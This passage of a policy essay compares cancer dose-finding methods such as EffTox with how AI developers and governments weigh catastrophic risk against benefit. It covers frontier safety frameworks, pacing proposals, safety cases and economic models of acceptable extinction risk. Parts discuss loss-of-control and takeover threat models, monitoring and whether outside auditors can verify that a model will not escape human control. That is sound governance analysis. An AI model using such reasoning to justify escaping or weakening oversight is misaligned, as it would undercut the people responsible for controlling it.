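Taking logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Clean steps | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A developer would need about 300 steps without an incident to show by counting that the risk per step is below 1%. The AI Futures Project gave 1% per month as an example of a limit. Confirming that a single company met this limit would take about 300 months, or 25 years, without an incident, assuming its monthly risk never changed.

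In practice even 300 clean steps might not be enough, because the next model is more capable than the earlier ones. Counting conversations instead of steps would not help much. A million conversations with one model are far from a million independent trials, since every copy has the same flaws, and perhaps none of the conversations gave the model an opportunity to do serious damage.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one person's prior for the risk of catastrophe per step is beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and another's is beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%. After ten steps without a catastrophe, their estimates are 0.9% and 5%, so the second is still more than five times the first. In a drug trial, patients' outcomes can soon outweigh a weak prior, but an estimate of catastrophic risk depends almost entirely on the prior. EffTox's rule of keeping a dose until the data show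 that it is very probably too toxic would also be useless here, because a record without catastrophes can never show that.

Other industries have safety limits that they could not verify by counting failures. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Confirming that directly would take three billion hours without such a failure. Nuclear engineers instead trace how smaller failures could combine into an accident. Researchers have begun to do this for AI, including with nine models of cybersecurity risk, and each step towards an accident may have its own data. For loss of control, however, nobody has observed the last steps, so somebody has to guess the probability that a warning turns into a disaster.

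In a trial, the two axes of a trade-off contour are the rates of response and toxicity among the same patients. For AI, the benefit might be an average over millions of users, while the risk is the probability of one event that would affect everyone, including people who never used the model.

### What does one more step add?

The benefit that matters for a scaling step is what the next model adds over the current one. Arguments about AI often use the much larger benefit of AI as a whole. In Merali's experiment, access to any model raised workers' base earnings per minute by 81%, and they would keep most of that gain if progress stopped.

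The experiment is also the nearest thing to a dose-response curve for AI's benefits, and the shape of the curve depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Change as models improved |
|---|---|
| Time per task, analytical work | About 11% less per year of progress |
| Time per task, work that needs other tools | About 5% less per year, which could be chance |
| Quality of analytical work by people using a model | None: about 4.35 out of 7 with weak and strong models alike |
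| Quality of the model's own answers on the same work | 0.51 points more for each tenfold increase in compute |

The strongest models scored above 6 on their own, but people who used them handed in work that scored about 4.3. Merali concludes that the users were making good answers worse. Efficacy keeps rising with dose when measured by the model's own answers, but it had levelled off when measured by the work people delivered. The plateau may not hold for every job. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that ten times the compute made the translators 12.3% faster and improved the quality of their work.

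These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In the later experiment, participants used them through a chat window with few tools, on tasks of 20 to 60 minutes. The weak result for work that needs other tools is therefore probably out of date.

Merali's figures also give a rough value for one step to a whole economy. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the productivity gain on those tasks and by labour's share of costs (57%). With the 81% gain from the models he tested, productivity across the economy would rise by about 9%. One more year of progress would raise that gain to 11%, and his headline estimate of 20% assumes a decade. A year's step would add nearly two percentage points to productivity, which is a lot for an economy. But this estimate is projected from short tasks and assumes that people everywhere use the better model.

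### Benefits that arrive too late

The Matchpoint investigators could see a response within eight weeks, and some of AI's benefits appear as quickly. A developer could give one group of workers the current model and another the new one, and compare their work on an agreed set of tasks within weeks. Like tumour shrinkage, any improvement would be real but only loosely connected to what people ultimately hope for.

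In science, the connection can be quite loose. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the company's Co-Scientist system ranked the same unpublished explanation first within two days. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his team had already done the work, but a laboratory given a new hypothesis would still have to test it.

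Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that AI may find promising molecules much faster than usual, but human trials still take years and most drugs fail in them. A regulator who measured efficacy by counting promising molecules would credit a model with many treatments that turn out not to work.

People often don't check for benefits even when they could. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for evidence on every AI medical device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had tested three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Many of the others may well help patients. The benefits of a general-purpose model would be harder to assess than those of these devices, which have a defined medical use in a field that routinely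 records outcomes.

The number of people using AI is a poor measure of its benefit. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of those in the United States thought the tools would improve the quality of their work. The tools might still save time, but counting users wouldn't measure how much.

Revenue is a quick measure of efficacy, since a company soon knows what customers will pay for a new model. But it counts sales taken from a rival's similar model, and it leaves out gains and losses to anyone who isn't a customer. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* similarly argues against measuring efficacy mainly by profit or growth, because benefits to society should count too.

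Productivity covers more of the economy, but it can rise while people are worse off. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI displaces the same number of workers either slowly or quickly. When the main phase of adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, retraining programmes become congested, and the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% to 26%. The faster path is better for market output only if AI raises productivity by at least 12.0%. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the calculation also gives some value to the time of people who no longer work. Even with perfect data, a 10% gain would therefore make the faster path look worse by the first measure and better by the second. These thresholds come from a calibrated model and concern how fast firms adopt AI, which may differ from how fast developers improve it.

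### When more benefit means a larger step

Taking benefit into account often lowers the dose chosen for a targeted cancer drug, because response levels off at higher doses. If AI's benefits keep growing with capability, the same reasoning could favour a larger scaling step than a risk ceiling would allow.

Suppose a developer can choose one of four steps, and a regulator would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophic risk for 20 units of benefit. All the numbers are invented. Each step's score is its benefit minus 20 times its risk in percentage points.

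| Step | Risk | Benefit if it levels off | Score | Benefit if it keeps rising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Large | 1.0% | 19 | −1 | 40 | 20 |
| Very large | 2.0% | 20 | −20 | 80 | 40 |

A 1% ceiling permits the large step whether benefits level off or keep rising. The benefit-risk rule picks the medium step in the first case and the very large step in the second. EffTox would not pick the very large step, because it also has a toxicity limit. But doctors set that limit higher for some diseases than for others, and a regulator who expected enormous benefits from AI could similarly raise the ceiling.

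Some people expect enormous benefits from AI. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it might slow progress across the whole economy. Merali's models scored increasingly well when they worked alone, which gives this view some experimental support.

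Against it, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They accept that AI is transformative. But if a hospital needs years to change how it works, or a drug needs years of trials, a better model adds little in the meantime. The flat quality of the work Merali's participants handed in looks like a small example of this.

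Institutions may also hold back benefits more than they hold back harm. A medicine helps nobody until it has been tested, approved and prescribed, but the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident did not need any institution to adopt them. Letting models work without people could get around slow institutions, and in Merali's data it would have raised quality from about 4.3 to as much as 6. But it would also remove the people who might notice problems, so benefit and risk could rise together.

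For benefits that depend on institutions, the levelling-off curve seems more likely over the months between two scaling decisions, but the rising curve is quite plausible over decades. A rule that counts only benefits seen before the next decision would therefore favour smaller steps, partly because the larger benefits would not yet have appeared.

A slower path may also lead to the same benefits later. Amodei expects a great deal from AI but still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the gain from taking a larger step now is getting the benefits sooner. That gain can still be large, since some patients will die waiting for a cure, but it is smaller than the full value of the cure.

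### Would an FDA for AI ask whether a model works?

Several people have proposed approving AI models as the FDA approves drugs. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, did so in October 2026. In the podcast remarks that IT之家 quotes, he said companies should have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had also talked about releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like an FDA drug, though the president's chief of staff soon softened his statement.

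Both proposals omit efficacy, whereas the FDA judges whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. *Safe before sale* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) describes how the agency requires more testing for riskier and newer products. A safety-only test for AI would have the same weakness as a toxicity-only phase I trial, because it would rest on an unstated assumption about the benefit.

If a model exposes people other than its customers to catastrophic risk, a regulator needs to know whether its benefits justify that risk. One could reasonably argue for leaving efficacy out, because someone who buys a chatbot can try it and cancel, while patients usually can't tell whether a drug has helped them. But customers judge only whether a model is worth its price to them, so a regulator can't tell from sales whether the benefits justify the risk to others.

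Requiring proof of efficacy would be difficult for AI. A drug company tests its product against an agreed outcome in people with a particular disease. Developers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims that specific, and AI Now Institute's *10 key insights from a rapid expert deliberation* (2024) reports a lack of consensus on what efficacy means for AI. The institute sees this as a good place for regulation to start, and wants developers to explain which problems a system addresses and what benefits it offers.

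Approval before release might also come too late. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug in people, long before it can sell the drug. AI developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues say far less is known about how developers make decisions about internal use than about public releases. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator should also have to approve some large training runs. Before training, a developer could only forecast the benefits, because the model would not exist yet.

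Opponents of approval want benefits counted too. Out of Control, citing unnamed experts, blames FDA delays in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for thousands of deaths a year. It argues that any safety assessment of AI must include the benefits lost to delay, and it would presume that a new model brings large benefits. The AI Now Institute says that clear evidence of AI's specific benefits is still lacking and that regulators should require developers to provide it.

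## Do today's AI scaling rules weigh benefit or only limit risk?

AI companies make most scaling decisions under rules they wrote themselves, while governments debate whether to approve AI models as they approve drugs. A risk ceiling leaves benefit out of the decision. Weighing benefit against risk includes it, but without a ceiling, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. EffTox combines the two methods by excluding doses that fail its limits on efficacy or toxicity, then ranking the rest by how they trade one off against the other.

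In the earlier example of four scaling steps, a rule built like EffTox with a 1% ceiling would pick the large step if benefits keep rising and the medium one if they level off.

### What the companies' frameworks limit

Four leading developers publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The current documents include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

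| Company | Condition for going ahead | Where benefit enters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The risk left after safeguards is acceptable | As a general aim | The company, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | The risk is acceptable | As a general aim | The company |
| Meta | Safeguards bring a dangerous model's risk down to "moderate or lower" | As something to consider, with no method for weighing it | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
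| Anthropic | Its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks | In a published explanation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust |

OpenAI's framework is the clearest example of a risk ceiling. It covers severe harms, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and if it is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. The procedure gives no weight to benefit, although OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the capabilities it tracks as dangerous. But the framework gives no overall figure for acceptable risk, so people who expect large benefits could set the ceiling higher without saying so.

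The same document is also the public summary of OpenAI's safety rules under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. OpenAI records why it considers those risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. If this is enough to satisfy the Code, a developer can comply without showing that its model has any benefits.

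OpenAI also handles doubt differently from EffTox, which keeps a dose until the evidence against it is strong. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is more cautious, but the consequence is milder, because crossing a threshold usually means adding safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for its release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%.

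Google's framework looks similar. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", with stricter precautions for more severe risks. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concluded that the April 2026 version improved on the previous one but still relied on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

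### Meta's stopping rule

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. Version 2, published in April 2026, replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta can now continue developing a model that reaches that threshold once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower".

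Under its written policy, Meta still cannot continue with a model whose risk it cannot reduce, so the rule has changed less than the label. Meta has also made the thresholds easier to reach: the main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, and now a model meets the threshold if it would be a material factor in one. Under the new label, however, continuing is the normal outcome, and the same two officials who assign the risk level decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

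Meta gives example figures for some risks. A model with dangerous biological capabilities should give safe answers or refuse at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. These figures are a little like EffTox's minimum response rate, since Meta published them before testing its next model. But they measure warning signs, and nobody knows how much raising this rate from 70% to 80% lowers the chance of a biological attack.

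Meta comes closest to EffTox's structure because it sets a risk limit and also intends to consider benefits. Staff list a model's expected benefits at the start of development, and the framework has a section on assessing them. That section mostly describes the difficulties, such as benefits that appear years after the risks and scientific advances that nobody can put a value on. The framework has no equivalent of EffTox's trade-off contour, so an outsider could not work out which of two acceptable plans Meta should prefer.

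Benefit does influence how Meta plans to use its safeguards. If a model is good at finding security flaws, Meta may give it first to people who defend software. Meta also sees advantages in letting trusted scientists use biological capabilities with fewer restrictions. By choosing who gets access, a company can improve the trade-off between benefit and risk without changing the model, much as a doctor can by giving a toxic drug only to the patients most likely to respond.

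### Anthropic's conditional ceiling

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its early policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

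Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This is a benefit-risk rule, but Anthropic does not say in advance how much benefit would justify how much risk. Physicians using EffTox must set this trade-off before the first patient enrols, whereas a Risk Report may cover models that people have been using for months. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require a new comparison with the benefits.

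A ceiling still applies in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a similar argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

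Neither commitment covers the situation in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but it does not promise to. This situation is arguably the most dangerous, and it is also where a pause by one company would achieve the least.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. They can publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them block a model.

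### Riskier than what?

A company can also defend a risky model by comparing it with existing models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and defines it as arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by Anthropic's board and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. When the industry's overall risk is high, the report must also describe the benefits of continuing. These may include Anthropic's own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially.

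OpenAI has a similar exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

The argument makes sense for a single release. If anyone can already download a model that helps with an attack, withholding a similar one prevents little harm. But each release also becomes part of the comparison for the next. Suppose companies may release any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten releases at that limit, the riskiest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6), even though every release followed the rule.

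A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. Meta mostly compares its models with a world without advanced AI, but it defines an uplift study as an experiment that measures how much a model helps people compared with a control group that has access to existing AI models. Those experiments will get easier to pass as existing models improve.

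Fixed baselines have the opposite fault. If an older public model already gives the same help as a new one, comparing the new model with the tools of 2021 counts that help as added risk again. A regulator would want to know both how dangerous the model is and how much danger its release adds. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

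Marginal analysis also becomes circular if every developer uses it. Two developers could each go ahead because the other will release its models anyway, even though each would stop if the other did. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a toxic dose at one hospital doesn't make a toxic dose at another more acceptable.

### Proposals to limit speed

In July 2026, AI company employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, called for pacing tools in *Pacing the Frontier*. Their case rested on benefit as well as risk, because society may need more time to realise AI's potential. But the statement sets no limit and gives no way to weigh benefit against risk.

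The AI Futures Project published four more concrete options the following month. In November, two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), went further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general.

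| Proposal | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, option 1 | All improvement in the most advanced models, for a time | All computing power goes to running models for customers |
| AI Futures Project, option 2 | How companies use computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety work that they publish |
| AI Futures Project, option 3 | Which models can help with AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago |
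| AI Futures Project, option 4 | Estimated risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month |
| Larsen and Dean | Computing power for research that makes AI more capable | At most 15% |
| Amodei's speed limit | Using a much more capable new model to improve later ones | None for the first 60 to 90 days |

Only the fourth option is a risk ceiling. The others limit speed, and applying them doesn't require estimating a particular model's risk or benefit. They are more like EffTox's ban on skipping untried doses, or waiting for one cohort's results before treating the next.

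Amodei's shortest waiting period is close to the eight weeks for which the Matchpoint investigators monitored each patient. The investigators could then use the outcomes to choose a lower dose for the next cohort, but Amodei's waiting period would end on schedule unless a government agency extended it, so its value depends on what people look for during it.

Under the fourth option, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would enforce a limit on it. The AI Futures Project thinks this would give companies a reason to use safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them advance when they had a strong argument for safety. Below the limit, each company would choose its own steps. Benefit would enter those choices through what customers are willing to pay, which leaves out gains and losses to everyone else. The group calls this option its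 best guess at the ideal system, but warns that it needs more preparation than the others and relies on subjective judgements that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse.

Larsen and Dean treat benefit differently, by shifting computing power from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers. In their illustration, research drops from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for better models but could use the current ones more, as if a hospital stopped raising the dose and treated more patients at the present one. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

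### Is the risk of a step fixed?

Amodei's proposed law would set a limit on acceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if it presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei cites benefit as his reason for not stopping AI development altogether, writing in his first essay that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

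But Amodei also objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks. In the second essay, he says this treats AI development like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, when the chance depends on how carefully people build and govern it. EffTox, by contrast, assumes that each dose has a toxicity rate that investigators can learn but cannot change. If six more months of safety work would halve a model's risk, the developer has to decide when to scale up, as well as by how much.

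Careful work does not remove the trade-off, though. Each delay has a downside, and at some point a developer has to accept the remaining risk or give up the model. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a law modelled on those standards would set its limit on risk too high.

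Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because the incentives do not align. Liability gives a company a financial reason to consider harm to other people, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe, so companies would give too little weight to the largest harms.

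Anthropic has begun to try some of this voluntarily. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay at the end of November. The delay is to last six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company will also test a 14-day waiting period before it uses new models for AI research.

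| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months until the same point |

These are Lifland's median estimates from the AI Futures Project's own model, and he stresses that the effect of the longer waiting period is very uncertain. The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because research continues during it. The figures are too uncertain to base policy on, but their ranking seems plausible. It suggests that a visible delay to one AI model may slow AI much less than a rule about how companies use the models they already have.

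### Could a safety case become a formality?

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Many people in the industry favour a version of pacing in which a company would have to stop until its safety case had convinced outside auditors. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this would mostly give dangerous development "a stamp of approval".

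He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements that no agreed method could settle. Companies and governments would press them to let progress continue, so they would probably approve. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover adds that even an honest and accurate auditor could act too late. If a company stops only when its next model is too dangerous to deploy, thieves may already be able to steal the methods for building it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Companies might also avoid tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour, since a bad result would stop their work.

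Westover also worries that safety cases could hold up development for too long, which would delay benefits and might let an adversary get ahead. This is compatible with his fear of a rubber stamp, because safety-case requirements, like EffTox's admissibility cutoffs, can be too strict or too lenient. If he is right about the state of the science, a strict auditor would reject every dangerously capable model, and a lenient one would have no firm basis for rejecting any.

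Anthropic used to define future safety levels by specific lists of controls, but found these too rigid for models that did not exist yet. An argument is more flexible because it can address whatever dangers a new model turns out to have. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

Outsiders have started to get better access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This should make bad evidence harder to hide. It does less to address Westover's main objection, because better-informed assessors still have no agreed way to turn the evidence into a probability of catastrophe.

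Lifland shares many of Westover's doubts but still supports giving the government power to block models. He expects disputed judgements but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

Westover would rather limit AI research directly for now, for example by banning the use of models less than six months old. An auditor can check a model's age more easily than its safety. But somebody still has to make the difficult judgement of whether the limit should be two, six or twelve months, which depends on how dangerous faster progress is and how much people lose by waiting. Limits on computing power have a further problem, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, but concede that they cannot precisely define the boundary between safety and capability research.

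Westover and Anthropic agree more than they appear to. Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment and thinks governments should eventually use it to judge the right pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic now says rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. They still disagree mainly about whether to slow down before that science exists. Westover's case for slowing down first is fairly strong, because a speed limit can start without that science.

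### Would slowing down help rivals?

The most common objection to pacing is that somebody else will get ahead. A law could largely solve this among companies in one country by applying the same limit to all of them, but the problem is harder to solve between countries. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause.

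The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could also steal American methods, and both would improve more slowly if American companies slowed down. Westover puts the American lead at several months and considers it larger than it looks, because so much Chinese progress follows American work.

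Some invented figures illustrate how strong this reply is. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and halves its pace. The table shows its lead if China continues at full speed, and if China slows by a quarter because it has less to copy.

| Length of the slowdown | US lead if China keeps its pace | US lead if China slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 4 months behind | 2 months |
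| 3 years | 10 months behind | 1 month behind |

Copying means that a slowdown of a year or two would shrink the lead much less, but it does not protect the lead indefinitely. It would also offer less protection if Chinese companies made more of the important discoveries themselves.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He and Mowshowitz both think the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined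 to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

A country's lead is an unusual benefit to weigh against risk, because it justifies extra risk only while the other country keeps going. If both slowed down equally, neither would fall behind, and the main drawback would be a longer wait for better medicines and other products. An agreement to slow down would remove much of the justification for extra risk, but each country would need to check that the other was keeping to it. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors verify how AI companies use their computing power, so that competitors can trust a company that says it has slowed down. For an agreement between the United States and China, the auditors would need access to companies in both countries.

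## How much catastrophic risk could AI's benefits justify?

To apply a benefit-risk rule to AI, somebody has to decide how much extra risk of killing everyone to accept in exchange for better lives. In EffTox, physicians set the trade-off between benefit and harm by comparing pairs of response and toxicity rates. For AI, a few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the trade-off from how people value money, risk and extra years of life. Their estimates of the largest risk worth taking range from about 1% to more than 95%.

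### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year that it runs. Jones, an economist at Stanford, sets out the calculations in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). To keep the problem simple, he lets all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. If the AI runs for *T* years, people should choose *T* to maximise:

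e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first term is the probability of survival. The second is utility, economists' measure of well-being, at the new level of consumption *c*, with death scored as zero. Running the AI a little longer adds g·c·u′(c) to the survivors' utility, but it also puts all of their utility, u(c), at risk with probability δ. Going on is worthwhile while δ·u(c) is smaller than g·c·u′(c), which is the same as:

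v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the risk must be below about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6) for AI to be worth starting.

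When to stop depends on how fast v rises as people get richer. For that, Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1

The constant ū reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it so that v is 6 today. The exponent γ controls how fast extra consumption loses its value. After consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

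Suppose the risk is 1% a year and today's consumption is set to 1. Then g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, v equals 6 + log c, and consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to reach 10. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, and consumption has to grow by only 57%.

| γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
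|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody in the table should start, because g/δ falls to 5 and v is already 6. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ at 2, an average American's utility is 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Someone that close to the limit has little reason to risk catastrophe for more consumption. Jones (2025) illustrates this in a set of slides with the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs.

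His second model adds the possibility that AI helps people live longer. The risk is now a single chance of extinction when people adopt the AI, and later years count for somewhat less than earlier ones. With γ at 2, the total welfare from a future with growth rate *g* and annual death rate *m* is:

W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

The 0.01 is the discount rate, adjusted for births. Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% death rate without AI, so W is 350 − 25 = 325. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if W with AI, multiplied by the probability of survival, is more than 325. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/W, where W is the value with AI.

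| What the AI brings | W, if γ is 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 467 | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. In the model, this doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years raise W even if people gain little from more consumption.

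If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and most people would probably agree. Their reaction is a reason to distrust the formula at extremes, but it doesn't establish the value of γ. Economists can study how people with ordinary incomes value money, but nobody has observed how people would value having 55 times as much.

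The medical result also depends on Jones's assumption that the death rate would stay at 1% forever without the risky AI. If ordinary medicine or a less dangerous AI would halve it 30 years later anyway, the acceptable risk must be lower than the table shows.

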